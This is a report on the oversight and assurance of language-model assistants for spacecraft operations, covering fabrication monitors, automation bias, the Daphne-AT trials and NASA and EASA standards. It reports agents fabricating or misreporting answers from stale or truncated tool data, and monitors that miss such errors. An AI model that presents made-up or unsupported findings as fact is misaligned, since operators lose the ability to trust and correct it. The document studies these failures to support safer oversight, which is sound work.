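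The same researchers tested a monitor that compares answers with structured tool outputs, such as database rows. Its code checks whether the main values in an answer appear in those outputs and recalculates simple totals. After an error, a second, stronger language model also checks for problems. If the monitor finds a problem, the agent can revise its answer. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

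The monitor helped much less with truncated data, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. When the monitor used the code checks but no language model check of the final answer, fabrication was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. A truncated result contains no error, so the monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 runs. The monitor would probably miss the stale battery reading too, because the 28.1 V in the answer matches the tool result.

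None of these studies tested the telemetry fields proposed for the battery query. Mazumder and Lia suggest timestamp checks for stale data but did not test them. The closest evidence comes from another experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, which varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received an explicit message that the data was unavailable. Correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with the explicit message.

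This is good reason to expect an explicit "no data" status to help, but it gives little guidance on where to set the coverage threshold for "no anomaly". If engineers require 100% coverage, one lost packet could turn a routine check into "partial data", and operators might learn to ignore the warning. If they require 90%, a three-hour query could miss 18 minutes of telemetry, more than enough to contain the three-minute battery dip at 07:42, and still return "no anomaly".

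## Do operators catch the wrong answers?

Almost every ground system described so far relies on an operator to catch the mistakes the software misses. In the German Aerospace Center's simulation, for example, the operator has to click "Confirm" or "Reject" before the agent sends a command. This only works if the operator looks for wrong answers and can recognise them.

### What an operator needs in order to disagree

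In the example of the stalled ground software, the model reports that battery 1 is healthy at 28.1 V when it has drained to 23.5 V. To catch this, the operator has to look up when the satellite took the reading. If that takes three minutes and the pass lasts ten, an operator who asks several questions can't check every answer.

The operator also needs to see the telemetry without going through the model. A display that draws on the same stalled software could show the same 28.1 V, so unless it marks the value as expired, the operator needs a separate source, such as the packets arriving at the ground station.

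Checking a diagnosis takes more expertise than checking a reading. Anyone can see that a timestamp is old, but an operator can recognize that a voltage dip was too large only if they know roughly how much a heater should lower the voltage. In *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, Li and Whittle sort mission control's work during spacewalks by the knowledge it requires. They consider monitoring highly suitable for automation because it follows rules and calculations, but troubleshooting less so because it also draws on experience. An operator needs much the same experience to judge a model's troubleshooting.

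The display can help by separating what the spacecraft measured from what the model inferred. In the battery example, 28.1 V and its sample time would appear as an observation and "healthy" as an inference. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype for spacecraft crews that keeps observations, inferences and actions separate. The paper shows that the parts work together but does not yet measure whether people diagnose faults better with the prototype.

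### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports instead of looking for evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision making*, using an aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants missed problems that the aid had not reported (errors of omission) and followed its bad advice (errors of commission).

Operators make an error of omission when they overlook a draining battery because the model called it healthy, and an error of commission when they switch off a camera because the model misdiagnosed a power shortage. A confirmation button can help prevent only the second error, because a model that reports no problem proposes no command to confirm.

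It is fairly natural to check an assistant less when it is usually right. If one answer in 50 is unsupported and each check takes three minutes, an operator spends about two and a half hours checking to find each unsupported one. People are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), so operators may check least during an emergency.

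### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

The most relevant experiments come from Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University, which built the assistant Daphne-AT for astronauts too far from Earth to wait for mission control. Daphne-AT monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. When one looks wrong, it compares the readings with the patterns of known faults, suggests causes and displays the procedure for fixing the problem.

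Selva told the podcast network TWiT in August 2025 that Daphne's question-answering interface now uses a language model, but that the group started with fixed templates in 2018. Much of the diagnosis relies on a knowledge graph of equipment, anomalies and procedures. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people work with a diagnostic assistant than of how they read a language model's answers.

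*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 12 people who had a background in science or engineering and an average age of about 25. Each had to resolve five simulated anomalies with Daphne-AT and five without it, under time pressure. They worked in a virtual copy of HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live for weeks on simulated missions.

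| Average score | With Daphne-AT | Without Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Awareness of the situation | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in awareness narrowly missed the usual threshold. The journal version, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), also reports that participants worked faster with the assistant and did better on the understanding part of the awareness score.

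More than 70% of the participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. Selva told TWiT that it almost always gave the correct answer in this experiment. That justifies their trust, but it also means the results don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong answer. The comparison was also fairly easy for Daphne-AT, since the alternative was a manual of about ten pages.

### Daphne-AT with professional crews

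The benefit disappeared when professionals used the assistant. Texas A&M Engineering reports that eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days in the real HERA habitat. Daphne-AT did not significantly change how quickly they resolved anomalies.

Selva thinks the HERA crews' experience and longer training explain part of this. The crews also had a better alternative than the students did, a one-page emergency chart that matches each pattern of readings to a cause and a procedure. Selva suspects that such a chart is good enough, and perhaps faster, for simple or recurring anomalies, and that an assistant is more useful when nobody knows what is wrong.

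Trust varied more between individuals than between groups. Josan (2024) reports in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* that trust scores averaged 30.7 for the laboratory participants and 26.0 for 16 HERA participants working alone. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the gap may well be due to chance. When the HERA participants worked in groups, their average was 30.6.

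Selva noticed that commercial pilots were more reluctant than others to use the assistant. At least one of them was also the mission commander and felt responsible for the outcome. This is only an anecdote, but some of that reluctance would be useful in a control room.

The first version of Daphne-AT also gave users little opportunity to challenge its diagnoses. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, explain that it could not take in users' observations. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a broken sensor, a crew member could look at the filter but could not enter the result. The group planned a version that would prompt users for such checks and update its diagnosis. In one HERA campaign, the researchers also dropped the natural-language interface, partly because speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory.

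### When Daphne was wrong

A later experiment, reported by Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, assigned each of 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, and the assistant explained its recommendations in only one of them.

The assistant's accuracy affected how well people diagnosed the anomalies, how demanding they found the work and how confident they felt, but it had no significant effect on how much they trusted the assistant. If this holds more generally, an operator's trust is a poor guide to whether a system works. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. Selva also told TWiT that in later studies trust rose and fell depending on whether Daphne got an answer right. Both findings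 could be true if people lose trust after an obvious mistake and soon regain it.

Explanations raised trust and performance. The performance figure combines cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't by itself show that explanations help people reject a wrong diagnosis.

The group's next experiment tested how well people perform when the evidence fits more than one fault. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic explanation, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with an advanced one that gave numbers and a detailed justification. People did significantly worse when uncertainty was high, but the advanced explanations made the drop in performance smaller. This is a good reason for an interface to show operators the competing diagnoses with their probabilities, provided that a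 tested program calculates the probabilities.

No published study measures how often spacecraft operators catch unsupported answers from a language model. Daphne's users were stand-ins for astronauts, and ground operators have different tools and training. The best available evidence on how many wrong answers people accept comes from medicine, where doctors also have to decide whether to believe software about a system they can't fully observe.

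### Doctors with a failing assistant

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each one. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% for the first ten sounds to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

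The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so their answers matched the wrong recommendation 42% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes without the recommendations. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did.

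Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the recommendation, which is often suggested as a way to keep people alert. But in the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial judgments had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers. They lost confidence in their own judgment sooner than they lost trust in the system.

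In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They intended the mismatch as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people. Heart sounds are also harder to verify than a voltage, which an operator can look up. The experiment more closely resembles a disputed diagnosis, such as whether a dip in voltage means that a battery is ageing.

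### Why explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy

An explanation gives readers something to evaluate, but they may judge whether it makes sense instead of whether it is true. Language models are very good at producing explanations that make sense. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic exchanges with pilots and found that they often sounded like controllers without making the right decisions. Operators can usually take fluent technical language as a sign that a colleague knows the subject, but not that a model does.

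A model's consistent tone can also hide the limits of its knowledge. A human specialist in spacecraft power will usually sound less certain about antennas. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that a language model gives advice on many subjects in the same tone, and that users who can't verify the advice have little basis for judging it.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students, who each analysed 80 medical images with different kinds of explanation from an AI system, or none. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the system. The most useful explanations combined text with a map highlighting the relevant part of the image. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match that of the recommendation, for example when the system was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information.

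For telemetry, this suggests putting the answer beside a plot with the suspect readings marked, although highlighting is not a reliable safeguard. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which an AI system drew boxes around suspected abnormalities on X-rays. Doctors were right 92.8% of the time when the advice was correct and 23.6% of the time when it was wrong. Marking the wrong readings could similarly draw an operator's attention away from the channel with the real fault.

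HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* covers a study from August 2026 in which clinicians were better at resisting incorrect advice when they saw only the prediction, without an explanation. The study also suggests having users commit to a hypothesis before they see the system's output, but the evidence for this is mixed, because a similar approach failed in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment.

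These results are consistent with the Daphne experiments, where explanations improved performance overall. An explanation can help people use good advice but can also make bad advice more convincing, so its net effect depends on how often the system is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI system could do. In three of those, people still sometimes relied on it too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

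An operator interface could avoid some of this by showing operators more of the source text and explaining less of it. Stanford University (2026) describes an assistant that works like an advanced "Ctrl + F" for pilots in emergencies, quickly finding the relevant information. A pilot who reads the procedure itself has less need to trust a summary. Engineers tried the assistant with US Air Force test pilots in a simulator and on a Learjet.

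### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the number of unsupported answers that operators fail to catch:

errors missed = answers × unsupported rate × share not caught

Suppose a control room receives 200 answers a day, 2% of them are unsupported, and operators miss 30% of those. Operators would then miss 200 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 1.2 unsupported answers a day, or about 440 a year. The 30% is only an assumption. If operators missed 42%, as participants did in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, they would miss about 1.7 a day. At 76%, the error rate of the doctors who received wrong advice about X-rays, they would miss about 3 a day.

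The last two terms are probably linked. If engineers halve the rate of unsupported answers to 1%, but operators then check less and miss 60% of them instead of 30%, 1.2 errors a day still get through. Missed errors fall in proportion to the unsupported rate only if operators stay equally careful, and automation bias is a reason to expect that they won't.

An average can also mislead because errors cluster. A stalled archive might spoil 30 answers in one morning, after weeks of good answers have left the operator poorly prepared to catch bad ones. The formula also counts a wrong timestamp in a routine report the same as a wrong diagnosis during an emergency. A control room would learn more by calculating the result separately for readings, diagnoses and proposed commands.

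### Scarce experts and junior staff

Supporters of these assistants argue that they let junior staff handle common faults and free experts for the hardest problems, as SpaceHMchat's developers intend. A company with thousands of satellites may not be able to hire enough experienced engineers, so many alarms would probably wait a long time if junior operators didn't handle them with an assistant.

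Some evidence suggests that inexperienced people benefit most. Daphne-AT helped the students in the laboratory but not the professionals in HERA, although the two experiments differed in other ways. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who were not specialists in the task gained considerably from annotated advice. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, as was nearly all the advice in the early Daphne-AT studies.

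Junior staff may be less able to recognise a wrong diagnosis. If they missed 60% of unsupported answers where experts missed 30%, the same 200 answers a day would leave 2.4 undetected errors instead of 1.2. A short course on the software probably won't bring them up to the experts' level. Researchers quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) conclude that brief training and a good algorithm are not enough to keep people safe.

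Experience may protect operators less than the objection implies, because it made no difference in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. However, only 11 of their 48 participants were experienced doctors, and their specialties varied widely. An engineer who had worked on a battery for ten years would probably be better than a newcomer at spotting a false claim about it.

Selva's suggestion about the emergency chart raises another problem for the staffing argument. Junior operators can safely handle familiar faults that have clear procedures, but they may need only a one-page chart for those. An assistant is more useful when the fault is complex or unfamiliar, which is when a junior operator is least able to judge its answer.

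The argument for junior staff is therefore strongest when the assistant finds documents and reports readings, which a newcomer can check against the source, and much weaker when it makes diagnoses. A mission could let junior operators handle alarms that match a written procedure and require them to pass the rest to an expert, along with the telemetry and the record of tool calls. The expert should ideally look at these before reading the model's diagnosis, although the heart-sound experiment suggests that people who form an opinion first may still abandon it.

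Schlicker and colleagues suggest that doctors who hand tasks to AI may lose their diagnostic skills. Junior operators who always start from a model's diagnosis may never acquire those skills, which would leave the mission with fewer experts able to disagree with the model in ten years. Regular practice on simulated faults without the assistant would reduce this risk, but it would take up some of the time the assistant saves.

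## What tests and standards would justify operational use?

Before a control room relies on an assistant, somebody has to set an acceptable error rate and show that the assistant stays within it. Most published trials are too small to show this. The aerospace standards help somewhat, but most of them are meant for software that behaves the same way every time.

### How much a small trial can show

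SpaceHMchat completed 49 of its 50 detection tasks (98%) at the first attempt. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 89% to 99.9%. The assistant's true failure rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about one task in nine or as low as about one in a thousand.

A perfect score also leaves a lot of room for failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still fairly compatible with a perfect score:

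(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 50 successes out of 50, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, a control room that receives 200 answers a day would get 12 bad ones. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, or one bad answer every five days, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and repeats of one scenario are not. If the model misreads a particular eclipse, it will probably misread the same eclipse again, so the tenth repeat adds little to the first. A rough correction is

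effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of repeats of each scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose engineers run 300 scenarios ten times each. If ρ is 0.5, their 3,000 trials are worth about 545, and a perfect score gives a bound of 0.55% instead of 0.1%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 300. Repeats are still useful for finding out whether the model's answers vary, but engineers who want a tighter bound should spend their time on new scenarios.

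The bound also applies only to the kind of question asked in the trial. An operator would learn very little about how the assistant handles a failing battery from three thousand correct answers about routine voltages.

### The age of the models

Many of the prototypes used models that were small or are now old. The German Space Operations Center's first tests included a model based on Llama 2, AISHGO's incident assistant uses Llama 3 8B, and the model on the International Space Station had 1.5 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 would probably choose tools better and make fewer reasoning mistakes, so the error rates from these experiments are a poor guide to how a new system would perform.

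A mission may not be able to use the leading models. If its telemetry is confidential, the mission needs a model that runs on its own computers, and a flight computer may have room only for a very small one. Some failures, such as accepting a stale reading that arrives without a timestamp, have little to do with how capable the model is.

Engineers therefore have to test the model they plan to use, with the prompt and tools it will have in operation. They can't use a large model's good score on a supplier's servers to justify running a small one on an office laptop, or a bad score from 2023 to rule out a current model.

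### Which rules are binding

Several aerospace documents cover software assurance, the work of showing that software does what it should and nothing harmful. NASA (2022) sets out the agency's software engineering requirements, and NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* adds safety rules. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* gives recommendations that explicitly cover language models and agents. European space projects can consult ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024).

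The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has made a proposal on AI trustworthiness (EASA, 2026). EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing a machine-learning standard with its American counterpart, SAE.

| Document | Field | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA software engineering requirements | NASA space and aircraft projects | In force until March 2027 | Yes, for NASA; for contractors if the contract includes them |
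| NASA guidance on AI | NASA projects | Published | No |
| ECSS handbook | European space projects | Published November 2024 | No |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | European civil aviation | Proposed November 2025 | Not yet |
| EUROCAE and SAE standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft systems and equipment | Draft | No |

NASA's online handbook combines requirements and advice (NASA, 2026), so the two are easy to confuse. The wording helps to distinguish them, because the engineering requirements use "shall" for an obligation and "should" for a recommendation. The guidance on AI mostly uses "should".

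### What NASA would require of an assistant

NASA sorts software by use into classes A to F and applies more requirements to the higher classes. A prototype assistant could be Class E. But that class excludes software used in technical decisions about operational systems, so the project would have to reclassify the assistant before operators relied on it for a live spacecraft.

Class D includes decision support for situations that are not mission-critical, so it might fit an assistant that looks up manuals for routine work. An assistant that explains alarms would probably be Class C, because a defect could cause operational problems. An assistant that sends commands would be Class B for an uncrewed spacecraft and Class A for a crewed one. If more than one class seems to fit, the project must choose the higher one.

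A commercial language model would presumably count as off-the-shelf software, which NASA requires projects to verify and validate to the same level as similar software they develop themselves. Projects must also keep checking whether defects reported by the supplier affect them.

The requirements are much stricter for safety-critical software. Under NASA's safety standard, this includes software that causes or contributes to a hazard, and the possible harm includes loss of a mission as well as injury. An assistant that only gives advice might qualify, because the standard's list of software-related causes to consider includes late data and wrong commands from an operator. A hazard analysis for the particular mission has to determine whether it does.

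Safety-critical code must pass tests that achieve 100% modified condition/decision coverage, which means they show that each condition in a decision can change the decision by itself. Suppose a program switches off a heater if the battery voltage is low *and* the heater is on. Engineers test it with both conditions true, then with only the first false, then with only the second false.

Measuring code coverage works well for a heater program but reveals little about a language model. The model's knowledge is in billions of numbers rather than a list of coded decisions, and one question may run nearly all of its code. NASA accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks. Its guidance recommends keeping AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the responsible authority approves a safety case. A safety case is a documented account of the hazards, the protections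 against them and the remaining risk. The guidance also acknowledges that nobody can yet provably certify AI for safety-critical roles.

### What the European documents add

The ECSS handbook advises on choosing data and on training, testing and using machine-learning models inside a "safety cage", in which conventional software limits the harm a model's output can do. It focuses mainly on supervised and unsupervised learning, so it seems more useful for a learned detector than for a language model that answers questions. An ESA project is developing verification methods that could extend the handbook, and telemetry anomaly detection is one of its test cases.

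ECSS (2025) lists a standard on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation, and marks it "N", which probably means it is new and still in preparation. If it is published, it would normally become binding when a customer such as ESA writes it into a contract.

The levels of human authority in EASA's proposal are useful for comparing assistants, although the proposal doesn't apply to spacecraft. At Level 0, AI processes information without a direct user or any link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

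An assistant that explains alarms would be Level 1. One that proposes a command and waits for the operator would probably be Level 1 too, since the operator makes the decision. If software could approve the command while an operator supervised, the assistant would move to Level 2. An onboard model that repaired faults between contacts would be Level 3.

EASA, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would require organisations to define the conditions in which a system will operate, test it with data that represents those conditions, and monitor it in use. The system would not be allowed to learn during operation, and any update would have to go through a controlled change process. Defining the operating conditions is hard for a chat window because an operator can type anything into it. A mission could still publish a list of the parameters, tools and kinds of question it has tested,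 and have the software refuse the rest.

EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, it released a new draft of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026).

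The joint EUROCAE and SAE standard is for builders of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, and it has no force until they publish it. In August 2025, SAE's target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International, 2025), but EUROCAE's is now 31 December 2026. Even after publication, spacecraft operators could apply parts of it only voluntarily.

### Answers that vary and models that change

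The main difficulty with all these documents is that conventional assurance starts from a specification. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test that the code does it. Brauer (2021), in *Handbook*, noted that ECSS's software quality rules suited deterministic control algorithms but not systems that learn. A requirement such as "raise an alarm below 24.0 V" has an obvious test, but "explain the alarm correctly" does not, because there are thousands of ways to ask the question and to word a correct answer.

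The practical alternative is to specify how often the assistant may fail. NASA recommends that projects set probabilistic acceptance thresholds before they deploy an AI system, and have people judge the ambiguous cases. For example, a mission might accept an awkward explanation in up to 5% of answers, and showing that the assistant meets this limit would take about 60 trials without a failure. It might allow a failing battery to be called healthy in no more than 0.1% of cases, which would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single accuracy score would not distinguish between these two errors.

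NASA also suggests generating several answers and comparing them, and declining to answer when confidence is low. Comparing answers can catch a cause that the model made up in one of them, but it won't catch an error that they all share. For example, if the archive returns a stale reading of 28.1 V, ten answers may all say that the battery is healthy.

When a supplier updates a model, trials of the earlier version are only indirect evidence about the new one. NASA recommends recording the versions of the model, prompts, tools and test questions together, and keeping a way to return to the previous version. A mission that runs the model on its own computers can decline the update, but a supplier may withdraw an old model from its servers.

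Repeating all 3,000 trials after every change might be impractical, but a smaller test can detect a large deterioration. If an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, a test of 300 varied questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If the rate rises only to 0.3%, the chance is about 59%. Even at the original 0.1% rate, the chance is 26%, so one failure doesn't prove that the update made things worse. Engineers would need to examine the failure and run more trials. This test is a reasonable way to reject a bad update quickly, but passing it is weak evidence that the failure rate is still no higher than 0.1%.

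### Is it enough to assure the tools and the command path?

Some of this effort may be unnecessary if tested software produces every number and an independent check blocks every dangerous command, because the language model then can't do much damage by itself. Engineers could apply the full assurance process to the tools and the command path, and treat the model as a convenient but fallible interface to them.

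NASA requires safety-critical software to check that the right conditions hold before it executes a safety-critical command, and to reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. It also requires that no single software action can set off an identified hazard. Conventional code can enforce all of these rules regardless of what the language model writes. EASA also considers independent checks when assessing AI-based tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on the output without that check.

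The argument fails when a command is needed but nobody sends it, because even a command path that works perfectly then has nothing to check. In the example of the stalled ground software, the model reports at 07:46 that a draining battery is healthy. The pass ends at 07:50 and the next begins at 09:15. A correct answer would have left the operator four minutes to switch off some equipment. After the wrong answer, the operator moves on to another satellite, and if the battery runs flat at 08:45, the next pass comes half an hour too late.

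A tested tool would have prevented this mistake by returning "no data". But the model could still misreport a correct result, or lead the operator to dismiss a real alarm as harmless. The operator therefore also needs an alarm that doesn't go through the model. Onboard FDIR that sheds load when the voltage gets too low would be better still, because it works without contact with the ground.

With a separate alarm, the chance that a fault goes unanswered is roughly

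P(wrong answer) × P(alarm misses the fault) × P(operator doesn't notice)

If these are 1%, 5% and 30%, the result is 0.015%, or about one fault in 6,700. The model alone would not have to meet that target. But multiplying the figures is valid only if the failures are independent. If the alarm reads from the same stalled archive, it will probably fail when the model does, and an operator whose displays use that archive will have little chance of noticing.

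Assuring the tools and commands first is sensible. That may be enough for an assistant that only finds documents or repeats readings the operator can check, but not for one that can lead an operator to stop investigating by saying that nothing is wrong. EASA's remark that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough also applies here.

### A test plan

A mission should choose its pass marks before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It should also record which errors would be dangerous. The tests can then move from recorded data towards live operations, and the assistant should have no access to the real command system until the end.

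Engineers would first replay real anomalies from the mission's archive and ask the assistant the questions an operator would have asked at the time. They have to remove any later anomaly report from the document store, or the assistant can look up the answer. Recorded faults are rarely numerous enough, so engineers would add simulated ones that vary in type, severity and operating state. Thirty faults in ten states at ten levels of severity make 3,000 scenarios, though they all share the simulator's mistakes and are not fully independent. The test set also needs healthy telemetry and false alarms, to check whether the assistant invents explanations for them.

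An expert would need 250 hours to mark 3,000 answers at five minutes each. Code can check the values and tool calls, so experts would only need to judge the causes and recommendations.

Engineers can rerun the same scenarios with tool failures, including timeouts, stale values, truncated series and empty results. The assistant passes if it reports what is missing and fails if it presents the gap as a finding. Engineers should score each kind of failure separately.

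Some test questions should have no answer in the telemetry or documents. On SpaceHMchat's laboratory rig, for example, a user might ask for the current from battery pack 5, which has no sensor. The assistant should say that no measurement exists. Engineers have to mix these questions with answerable ones and measure how often the assistant answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it should answer. Otherwise, a program that always declined would get a perfect score.

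**Tests with operators.** Operators would then handle simulated passes with and without the assistant, which would be made to give some wrong answers. The most useful measure is probably the time until they take the right action, because it includes time lost to misleading answers. NASA also recommends measuring how often people override an AI system. A low rate could mean either that the answers are good or that nobody is checking them, but operators' responses to the planted errors would distinguish the two. Twelve operators who each handle 20 scenarios don't provide 240 independent trials, because each person's habits affect all 20 of their results.

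**A trial alongside normal operations.** Finally, the assistant would receive live telemetry while operators worked without seeing its answers. Engineers would compare those answers with the operators' log and with what later proved true. This can reveal problems that don't appear in a simulator, such as unexpected gaps in the data or abbreviations that only one team uses.

At 200 questions a day, the trial would produce 3,000 answers in 15 days, but nearly all would concern healthy spacecraft. The ESA mission that PHOENIX plans to use had 118 labelled anomalies in 14 years, or about eight a year, so a six-month trial on a similar mission would include around four. Even if the assistant handled all four correctly, its failure rate on real anomalies could still be as high as about 53% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/4)). A large constellation would collect evidence much faster, although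 the same battery defect on a hundred satellites would be closer to one independent test than to a hundred.

A live trial therefore can't replace the tests with recorded and injected faults, and a mission with few anomalies may never gather enough live evidence to support a 0.1% bound. The mission could still start by showing operators the assistant's readings and document searches, which they can check at the source, and hold back diagnoses until they pass the larger test. Permission to send commands should come last, one type of command at a time, starting with those an operator can undo at the next contact.
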